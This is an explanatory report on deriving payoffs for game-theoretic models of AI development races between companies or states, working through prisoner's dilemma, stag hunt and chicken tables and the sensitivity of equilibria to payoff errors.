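# Deriving payoffs for game-theoretic models of AI competition from data

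## What is a payoff, and what does an equilibrium claim assert?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the past decade, researchers have applied it to competition in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments choose how fast to develop more capable systems and how much care to take. These models usually end in a statement like "both sides race". That statement follows from the model's payoffs, which are numbers for how much each side values each possible outcome. In most of these models, the researchers chose the numbers themselves. Deriving payoffs from data means basing these numbers on observations as far as possible.

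### A game in one table

The players in a game are those who make choices, here two AI developers, A and B. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that may arise. If each player moves once, without seeing the other's move, a strategy is a single action. In the simplest models of AI competition, each developer can either *race*, which means developing faster with less caution, or *hold back*, which means developing at the safer pace. A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, given that player's goals and beliefs.

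| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, which uses them for two prisoners deciding whether to confess. The AI labels are invented for illustration, and nobody measured these values for real developers.

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. The same holds for B, so both will race. This is the table's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

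An equilibrium claim is therefore conditional on the players, their available actions and their payoffs. Given these, no player gains by changing their action alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome (both developers here would prefer 3 each to 2 each), and real players may not reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats equilibria as tools for analysis rather than forecasts, and notes that people have to play even a game this simple repeatedly to learn its equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium is a statistical variant for players who choose better actions more often but not always.

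Regret measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. A player's *regret* is the most that player could gain by changing strategy alone. If both developers hold back, each could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, so each has a regret of 1. If both race, each has a regret of zero, as every player does in a Nash equilibrium. An *approximate equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player's regret exceeds a stated small amount, so "both hold back" qualifies only if a regret of 1 is considered small. Papers differ in how they combine players' regrets into a single figure. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald's survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) uses the largest regret of any player, which is 1 when both hold back, while *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) uses the sum, which is 2.

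Approximate equilibrium matters once payoffs come from data, because data contain errors. Suppose every payoff in a table is within ε of its true value. At an exact equilibrium of that table, no player would gain by switching if the table were correct, but the listed payoff from staying may be ε too high and the listed payoff from switching ε too low. The true regret can therefore be as large as 2ε, but no larger. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves a more general form of this bound.

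### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order of its payoffs. These are usually labeled T (temptation) for racing while the rival holds back, R (reward) when both hold back, P (punishment) when both race, and S (sucker) for holding back while the rival races. Other orders give other *game classes*. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) shows the three best-known classes side by side, using small numbers. The table below uses Clifton's numbers with this section's action names; the mixing frequencies were calculated for this report.

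| Game class | Order | T, R, P, S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 0, −1, −2, −3 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Both hold back; both race; each races with probability 0.5 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 1, 0, −10, −1 | A races and B holds back; B races and A holds back; each races with probability 0.1 |

The equilibria with probabilities are in *mixed strategies*, where a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The others are in *pure strategies*.

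Clifton names two differences that explain the pattern. "Greed" is T − R, the gain from racing when the rival holds back. "Fear" is P − S, the loss avoided by racing when the rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma both are positive, and neither side can rely on the other's promise to hold back because each would gain by breaking it. In a stag hunt only fear is positive, so a developer who is sure the rival will hold back has no reason to race. In chicken only greed is positive, so each side wants to race while the other holds back, and both do worst if both race.

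The signs of those two differences determine the pure-strategy equilibria, because a player's best reply depends only on comparing that player's own payoffs for a given move by the rival. *Ising model versus normal form game* (2009) bases its classification of two-by-two games on this fact. Whether R is above P does not affect the equilibria, but it does affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If P is above R, the game is what *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists as deadlock, T > P > R > S. Both players still race, but both prefer this to mutual restraint, so there is no better joint outcome for a treaty to secure. A modeller who has shown that racing dominates therefore also has to show that R is above P to establish that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

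All these examples give both players the same order of payoffs, which is unusual among the possible games. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways without ties, which makes 576 games. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reduces these to 144 by ignoring the names of the strategies, and to 78 by also ignoring which player is which. Only 12 of the 78 are symmetric. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, reports that 108 of the 144 games have one pure-strategy equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. Asymmetry is not unusual in AI, where one developer may lead and another trail. Suppose A has stag hunt payoffs and B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A would reciprocate restraint, but B will race in any case. A can work that out, and A's best reply is to race as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia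 of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) treats this as a dilemma in its own right, one that depends on each player knowing the other's ordering.

### When the sizes of the payoffs matter

Payoffs that only rank outcomes are *ordinal*. Replacing 3, 2 and 1 with 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 changes nothing in an ordinal game. Ordinal payoffs are enough to find pure-strategy equilibria when the outcome in every cell of the table is certain. This helps when working from evidence, because a ranking is much easier to support than a magnitude.

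A mixed-strategy equilibrium depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. In Clifton's chicken game, each player races with probability 0.1, so the two collide one time in a hundred. If the payoff from a collision is −2 instead of −10, the order stays the same, but each player races half the time and they collide one time in four (my arithmetic, with −2 as an invented value). Payoff sizes matter in stag hunts too, because they determine how likely a player must think it is that the rival will hold back before holding back becomes the better choice. That threshold is 0.5 with Clifton's numbers. It is 0.8 with the numbers in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), where a player who does not cooperate gets 8 regardless and mutual cooperation gives each player 10.

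The sizes of the payoffs can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, where they cannot change the equilibrium. If R is below the average of T and S, the two players can do better than mutual restraint. With the invented values T = 10, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, two players who each toss a coin to choose between racing and holding back expect 3.75 each, compared with 3 if both hold back.

Models of AI competition need the sizes of payoffs as well as their ranking, mainly because outcomes are risky. Racing brings some chance of winning and some chance of disaster, and knowing that winning beats a draw and a draw beats disaster is not enough to decide whether a ten percent chance of disaster is too much. The modeller has to average the payoffs over the possible outcomes, and that average depends on their sizes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models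 two developers who each choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely. Two safe developers get 59 each, and a safe one facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe developer gets 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but it also runs a private risk p of losing everything, so its expected payoffs are these figures multiplied by 1 − p. Below p = 0.515, the only equilibrium is that both develop unsafely. Between 0.515 and 0.921 there are two pure equilibria, both safe and both unsafe, and above 0.921 only the safe one remains. Changing p alone therefore moves the game through four classes (own arithmetic): deadlock below about 0.13, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 0.515, a stag hunt up to 0.921, and above that a game in which safety dominates.

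A payoff suitable for averaging is *cardinal*, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to construct one from choices between gambles. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the player considers equally good, and the outcome's value is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Suppose a developer ranks leading the field safely first, an agreed slowdown second and catastrophe last. If it considers the slowdown exactly as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of leading safely and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the slowdown is worth 0.9. That number already reflects the developer's attitude to risk. The method assumes that the player chooses consistently, for instance that it values a gamble over gambles the same as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

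The analyst chose the 0 and the 1, just as the makers of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales chose different zeros and degree sizes. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice or equilibrium. Only the ratios between payoff differences are meaningful, so a modeller can't compare one player's 0.9 with another's, or add the two, without a further assumption. The size of a regret also depends on the scale. A regret of 1 is significant on a scale from 0 to 4 but negligible on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so a modeller who reports a "small" regret should also give the range of payoffs.

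### Money, worth and belief

A payoff is supposed to cover everything a player cares about, but modellers often use profit alone because companies publish accounts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms for which a disaster matters only because it ends their profits. They add in a footnote that firms which also counted some of the losses to society would find it easier to sustain a slower pace. Games with the same revenues could therefore have different equilibria, depending on what else the people in charge care about.

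Players who care about more than money can still face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints who want only to feed starving children, each in a different city, and who face a prisoner's dilemma over a donor's money. Two laboratories could be in the same position if each sincerely believes the world is safer when it leads.

What an outcome is really worth to an actor can also differ from what the actor believes it is worth. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to put a person's own probabilities, right or wrong, into the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and John Harsanyi later showed how to solve games between such people. The difference between real and believed worth can be large when nobody knows the odds. In the race with the private risk p, suppose both developers believe p is 0.3 when it is really 0.7 (invented values). Against a safe rival,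 they expect unsafe development to yield 85 and staying safe to yield 59. Against an unsafe rival, they expect 48 and 5. Both will therefore develop unsafely. But unsafe development would really yield only 36 against a safe rival, so each would do better to stay safe if the other did.

Predicting what the developers will do requires their *perceived* payoffs, which assume a risk of 0.3. An adviser to one developer needs that developer's *actual* payoffs and the rival's perceived ones, because the rival will act on what it believes. If the rival still believes the risk is 0.3, it will develop unsafely, and the advised developer will still get 20 from developing unsafely and only 5 from developing safely. The best advice may therefore be to show the rival the evidence about the risk. From here on, "payoff" without an adjective means perceived payoff.

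### Three origins of payoffs

*Hand-specified* payoffs are numbers or symbols that the modeller chooses without estimating them. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm's profit grow exponentially with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, at rates α and β, and say they chose this form to simplify the analysis. They prove that racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, a slower pace is one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. The proof shows where the boundaries between these cases lie without assigning values to the symbols, but those values are needed to tell which case the real industry is in.

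For *calibrated* payoffs, the modeller chooses the form but takes some of the parameters from outside. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of catastrophe. He marks which inputs are targets from elsewhere, which are assumptions and which he fitted. The targets include an 18-month period of rapid progress and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan acknowledges that they are judgments, so calibrating to them ties the model to another group's opinion rather than to a measurement. He also sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, which makes their racing speed an input to the model. The output is the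 comparison with a common rule, under which the same period would last 69 months.

*Estimated* payoffs are calculated from observations or simulation runs, using a statistical procedure that also estimates their error. The closest examples concern software agents rather than the firms that build them. In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), agents play a game repeatedly with fixed styles of play, and the average result for each combination of styles fills one cell of a payoff table. A table built this way is called an *empirical game*. Because each cell is an average over runs, the analyst can calculate the likely error due to chance and reduce it with more runs. If the simulator does not match the world, however, more runs will not correct the error this causes, and the calculated error does not include it.

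## Where do models of AI competition get their payoffs?

Most models of AI competition use hand-specified payoffs. Some modellers choose numbers, many leave the payoffs as symbols, and a few take one or two figures from outside sources.

### Two early models

Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI, and each team decides how much care to take. More care slows progress but lowers the risk of disaster. The main variables are the teams' capabilities, what they know about each other's capabilities, and the "enmity" between them, which sets how much a team minds losing to a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied how the risk of disaster changes with each variable. One result is that teams can become more reckless when they know more about each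 other's progress. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon object that the model leaves out the incentives behind the players' investment decisions.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) chose numbers for the payoffs in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*. In their main example, a developer who works safely needs 100 rounds to reach the goal, and the first to get there wins a prize of 10,000. Each round also brings a benefit of 4, and working safely subtracts 1 from a developer's payoff. A developer who skips safety works 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a disaster. Players copy strategies that are doing well, with occasional errors, instead of calculating an equilibrium, and the model shows which strategies spread. Han and colleagues say they use a model because there is too little data to predict the risks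 and outcomes accurately.

In this example, the prize is so much larger than the amounts earned each round that the payoffs can be estimated from the prize alone (own arithmetic). Two safe developers share 10,000 after 100 rounds, which is 50 per round each. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds and earn 75 per round each. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, which is 150 per round, and the rival gets nothing. The unsafe payoffs must then be multiplied by the probability that no disaster happens.

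If the probability of disaster is below 0.33, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. But Han and colleagues find that safe development spreads only when the probability is above 0.78. Between these values, all developers would be better off working safely, but most do not. The share of the population that always skips safety falls from 81 percent at a probability of 0.75 to almost zero at 0.9.

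Doubling the prize would double all four payoffs, so it would not move these boundaries. The boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. If skipping safety made developers three times as fast, the boundaries would be 0.67 and 0.89. The important number is therefore s, which is assumed to be 1.5.

The number of rounds needed to reach the goal also matters. If it takes a million, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and each round's small benefits and costs decide the result. In that case, developers who start safely and then copy their rival's last move can limit unsafe development, even if monitoring is poor. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing the imminent arrival of very capable AI could itself speed up the race. Such announcements change the perceived payoffs.

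### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon work at RAND, a US policy research organization. Abraham and colleagues model two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Exactly one of the countries will develop it. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The payoffs have four parameters:

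- A is the value to a country of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting the AGI that the other country developed.
- x is the probability that a country which holds back comes first when its rival races. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both countries make the same choice, each comes first with probability 0.5.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

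If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of A or B, so its expected payoff is 0.5A + 0.5B. If both race, the chances are the same but each also loses c. If only one races, it gets A with probability 1 − x and B with probability x, and both again lose c. The table gives country 1's expected payoffs, and country 2's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
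|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 races** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The equilibria depend on how much country 1 gains by racing, which is the bottom row minus the top row. This gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c if country 2 holds back and (0.5 − x)(A − B) if country 2 races. We can call (0.5 − x)(A − B) the *first-mover margin*, because racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second.

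The cost c appears in only one of these two results. A country whose rival races will pay c whatever it does, so c can't influence its choice. As long as first place is worth more than second, racing is therefore always the best reply to racing. If the rival holds back, the choice depends on whether the margin is larger than c:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, racing is a dominant strategy. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, because it saves them c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
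- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, "both hold back" and "both race" are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. By the order of its payoffs it is a stag hunt.

With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the margin is 1.6. If c = 1, a country gets 6.6 for racing alone, 6 if both hold back, 5 if both race and 3.4 for holding back alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 2, racing alone yields only 5.6, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so a country does better to hold back as long as its rival does.

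Abraham and colleagues give none of the four parameters a value. Their introduction cites large sums, including a McKinsey estimate that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a Goldman Sachs projection of $200 billion in annual investment. These figures explain why countries might want to race, but they could not be used in the table. The threshold depends on A − B, the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second, and a worldwide total includes benefits that the second country would also get by adopting the technology. The cost c is just as hard to fill in because it enters the table as a certain loss, so it has to combine the probability of a catastrophe with its severity.

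Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, which is fair for the parameter values, since readers can choose their own. The structure is less neutral, because it makes racing the best reply to racing whatever values the reader chooses. It also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation.

They also analyze a version played over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it arrives. If each country commits to one strategy, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when its return exceeds the return from racing alone by more than (margin − c)(1 − p)/p. If the margin exceeds c by 1, for example, the required difference is 1 per round when p is 0.5 but only 0.11 when p is 0.9 (own arithmetic with invented values). The interim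 returns are the part of the model closest to what companies already report, such as revenue, but Abraham and colleagues leave these as symbols too.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), changes the payoffs step by step. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. It then adds potential AGI-enabled weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. But adding the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation can create conditions for cooperation. The players are the same two countries throughout, so the prospects for cooperation depend on which consequences the modeller counts.

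### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

In the RAND model, a large enough c makes restraint possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. He models two players who can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of AGI, f the follower's share of it, q the probability that the AGI is safe, D the cost of ruin and I the cost of the investment. The expected payoffs are:

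- Leader: (1 − f)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- Follower: fqV − (1 − q)D

Both lines contain the same loss, (1 − q)D, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2f)q), however large D is. With the invented values I = 1, q = 0.5, D = 10 and f = 0, a player will deploy once V exceeds 2, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. If V is 5, the leader expects −3.5 and the follower −5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and this range widens as D grows.

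Tan's model and the RAND model agree about a country whose rival is racing, since the shared cost cancels out in both. Their results appear to conflict because Tan only compares leading with following a rival who deploys anyway, while Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens if the rival holds back. Tan draws this distinction himself and describes the rival's acceleration as the default once the race has begun. His model assumes this, but whether real competitors behave this way is an empirical question.

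Tan leaves his payoffs as symbols, except for the follower's share, which he assumes is close to zero because the first AGI would let its owner dominate every field. In the example above, a follower's share of 0.4 would raise the deployment threshold from 2 to 10, and with equal shares nobody would have a reason to deploy first (own arithmetic). Neither threshold includes the growth or volatility of V, which can be estimated with methods from finance.

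The harm from a catastrophe, D, affects the gain from leading again if the players disagree about safety. If a player believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.4, then with D = 10 this difference adds 2 to the gain from leading, and a larger D would add more. Tan supports this part of the model with public statements by the heads of AI companies, who have justified their own haste by claiming to be more responsible than their rivals. These statements are evidence about the direction of perceived payoffs, though a company has reasons to make them whether or not it believes them.

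### A catastrophe risk taken from surveys

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to deriving payoffs from data than the models above. Roussel and colleagues ask when pausing the development of superintelligence would be in the interest of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Roussel and colleagues allow this loss to be greater than the value of winning.

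A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe. A state that races and wins causes one with probability 0.15. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states, on which of them race, and on a parameter σ for technological uncertainty. Four regions result:

- *Preemption*: the only equilibrium is that both race.
- *Trust*: "both pause" and "both race" are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
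- *Safe harmony*: the only equilibrium is that both pause.
- *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas show where these regions lie. In their first example, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. If the states are equally capable, preemption holds while C is below 1.6, trust from 1.6 to 8.9, and safe harmony above that. If the frontrunner is instead far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, preemption ends at 1.4, subversion lasts from 1.4 to 3.6, and safe harmony begins above 3.6 (own arithmetic). In the subversion region, the frontrunner is so likely to win that it can be careful, which gives the laggard a chance to overtake it.

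The 15 percent is the only number that Roussel and colleagues base on outside evidence. They cite three results from surveys of experts. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5 percent. Between 38 and 51.4 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. An older survey found a total probability of 31 percent for bad or extremely bad outcomes.

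None of these figures is 15 percent, and Roussel and colleagues show no calculation that derives 15 percent from them. If between 38 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, the median answer was near 10 percent or below. The 31 percent figure also covers outcomes other than loss of control. The surveys are as compatible with 8 or 20 percent as they are with 15.

Another problem is that the surveys, as Roussel and colleagues describe them, concern the transition to superintelligence as a whole, while the model requires the probability of a catastrophe *given* that a state raced and won. Experts who expected developers to take some care would have given a higher figure for a reckless race. The surveys cited also do not support the assumption that a state which pauses and then wins carries no risk.

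The choice matters because, in the formulas, the 15 percent of safety that a racing state gives up also determines how much speed it gains, and no survey asked about speed. Racing raises a state's chance of beating an equally capable rival from 50 to 82 percent if σ is 0.1, and to 68 percent if σ is 0.2. The table shows the results for equally capable states if the figure is 5 or 31 percent instead of 15 (own arithmetic, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1).

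| Risk if a racing state wins | Only "both race" | Both equilibria | Only "both pause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | C below 2.9 | C from 2.9 to 5.2 | C above 5.2 |
| 15% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 31% | C below 0.5 | C from 0.5 to 22.6 | C above 22.6 |

A higher risk makes it easier to sustain a pause that both states have already adopted. It also makes a one-sided pause harder to justify, because in this model a more dangerous race is always faster.

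Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C, but they argue that states increasingly perceive it as high. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, polls in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed. This evidence suggests that perceptions of C are rising, but it can't show whether C is above or below 1.6, and much of it comes from people who will not make the decision. By contrast, Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 AI action plan, which emphasizes national leadership in AI, as a sign of pressure to accelerate.

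The next table shows where each parameter comes from in four of these models.

| Model | Value of winning | Value of losing | Speed gained by racing | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 10,000, chosen | No share of the prize, assumed | 1.5 times, chosen | Probability varied from 0 to 1 |
| Abraham and colleagues | Symbol A | Symbol B | Symbol x | Symbol c |
| Tan | Symbol V | Share assumed near zero | No separate parameter; the first to deploy wins | Symbols for probability and cost |
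| Roussel and colleagues | 1, by definition | 1 − W, with W set to 1 or 0.7 | Follows from the 15% and a chosen σ | Probability of 15%, chosen with reference to surveys; cost C varied |

### Which game is the AI race?

Many writers assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Its scenarios include the preferences that create these games. In one, a defense minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons, and the text states that the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival accepts limits. This is reasonable for testing language models, but it is not evidence about the preferences of real ministers.

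Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argue that a race would maximize the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so a rational state would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

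In a very small model, this conclusion depends on how likely doom is and how bad it is compared with how good winning is. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability p of doom, which gives everyone a payoff of −D. Otherwise the builder gains W. When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive only if p is below W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a player whose rival is holding back cannot lose the race.

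The ratio of D to W is therefore decisive, and a model must use the ratio as the decision-makers see it. Someone who counts the lives of everyone on Earth may put it very high, while a leader who expects superintelligence to extend his own life by centuries may put it close to one. Players can also disagree about p. If one side thinks the game is a stag hunt and the other has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, both will race, as in the mixed case described earlier.

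The small model and the RAND model also differ in what happens to a country that holds back. In the RAND model, that country still has an even chance of developing AGI first, without the added risk, so the temptation to race is only the value of a somewhat better chance of coming first. In the small model, that country has no superintelligence, so the temptation is the full value of superintelligence. A modeller using data has to decide whether a real agreement would be more like slowing down, as in the RAND model, or stopping, as in the small model, because the two have different payoffs.

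Chicken can appear if a second racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. Their table allows it if c is negative, meaning that racing benefits everyone. The table also lists a case in which second place is worth more than first and the cautious country is more likely to win, but their formulas do not produce chicken there if c is positive. A positive c rules out chicken because they apply the same c whether one country races or both do, an assumption they suggest relaxing in future work. Suppose, with invented values, that one racer harms each country by 1, two racers harm each by 5, and the first-mover margin is 3. A country then gains 2 by racing against a rival who holds back, and loses 1 by racing against a rival who races. Each country does better to race only if the other holds back, which makes the game chicken.

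The models also differ on whether one country can make the world safer by holding back alone. In the RAND model it can't, because the rival's racing already creates the full danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on who wins, so a cautious state that still wins prevents a catastrophe. That is why they find a region in which pausing is the only equilibrium, while Abraham and colleagues find none under their main assumptions. Whether holding back alone helps depends on the technology. The winner's caution matters most if the main danger is an accident in the first superintelligent system, but it may come too late if the main danger is the spread of harmful tools during the race.

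Each of these games also needs a value for the advantage of winning. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. Abraham and colleagues mention that a latecomer might even benefit from the first mover's efforts. In their model, a smaller gap between A and B lowers the first-mover margin, and once the margin falls below c, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

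## How far can wrong payoffs change the equilibrium?

An error in a payoff changes the equilibrium only if it reverses one of the payoff comparisons that the equilibrium depends on. A small error can therefore change the equilibrium if the payoffs being compared are close, even when a larger error elsewhere would not.

The RAND table is a convenient test case because it needs only a few numbers. Suppose that developing AGI first is worth A = 100 to a country, that coming second is worth B = 40, and that a country which holds back while its rival races comes first with probability x = 0.3. The first-mover margin is then (0.5 − 0.3)(100 − 40) = 12. Suppose also that racing adds some probability of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 200, so c is that added probability times 200. All values in this example and its variants are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

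### One percentage point of risk

| Payoff to a country | Added risk 5% (c = 10) | Added risk 7% (c = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 72 | 68 |
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 60 | 56 |
| Holds back alone | 48 | 44 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent and a stag hunt at 7 percent, with the boundary at 6 percent, where c equals the margin. The survey figures that Roussel and colleagues cite range from about 5 to 31 percent and are answers to a different question, so nobody could use them to tell which side of such a boundary the real game is on.

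"Both race" is an equilibrium on both sides, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium on only one. An error of two percentage points here therefore doesn't affect the claim that racing is an equilibrium, but it could overturn the claim that each country would break any agreement to hold back.

The other parameters have boundaries as well. The next table starts from the 5 percent case and changes one parameter at a time.

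| Parameter | Assumed value | The game becomes a stag hunt when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of coming first, A | 100 | below 90 |
| Value of coming second, B | 40 | above 50 |
| Chance of coming first when holding back alone, x | 0.30 | above 0.33 |
| Added probability of catastrophe | 5% | above 6% |
| Loss in a catastrophe | 200 | above 240 |

If several errors push the game in the same direction, each can be much smaller and still change it. With A = 96, B = 42, x = 0.31 and an added risk of 5.2 percent, the margin is 10.26, which is below c at 10.4, so the game is a stag hunt. Each of these four values is within 5 percent of the original.

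### A second racer who adds to the danger

The form of the payoffs can affect the equilibrium more than the numbers in it. As described earlier, the RAND game can become chicken if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 10, as before, but two racers lower it by 25. A country now gets 72 for racing alone, 70 if both hold back, 48 for holding back alone and 45 if both race. A country that expects its rival to race now does better to hold back, so the game is chicken.

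The resulting game depends on how the danger that the first racer creates and the danger that the second racer adds each compare with the margin of 12.

| | Second racer adds less than 12 | Second racer adds more than 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer adds less than 12** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer adds more than 12** | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |

The RAND table assumes the second racer adds no risk, so it can produce only the games in the left-hand column. The second racer can add some risk without moving the game out of that column. If each racer carried an independent 5 percent risk, the total with two racers would be 9.75 percent. The second racer would add 9.5 to the expected loss, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. But if each racer added 7 percentage points, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, whereas the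 RAND form gives a stag hunt at 7 percent. A survey that collects a single probability of catastrophe from each expert can't distinguish these cases, because the answers don't show how the probability depends on the number of racers.

### Why mixed strategies are so sensitive

The chicken game has two pure equilibria, in which one country races and the other holds back. In the third equilibrium, each country races with probability 0.4. A country facing such a rival expects a payoff of 61.2 from either action, so it is willing to choose at random.

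Now suppose the modeller estimates country 1's payoff from racing alone as 72, but the true figure is 74. Abraham and colleagues note that countries might differ in this way because one values first place more or is better at shifting the risks onto others. In the new mixed equilibrium, each country must be indifferent between racing and holding back. Country 1 gains 4 by racing if country 2 holds back and loses 3 if country 2 races, so it is indifferent only if country 2 races with probability 4/7, or about 0.57. Country 2's payoffs have not changed, so country 1 must still race with probability 0.4 to keep country 2 indifferent.

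The error in country 1's payoffs changes the prediction for country 2. Country 1 has more to gain from racing, but it races no more often than before. This is true of mixed equilibria in general, and it makes them awkward to use as forecasts, because a modeller who wants to predict what one developer will do needs accurate payoffs for the *other* developer.

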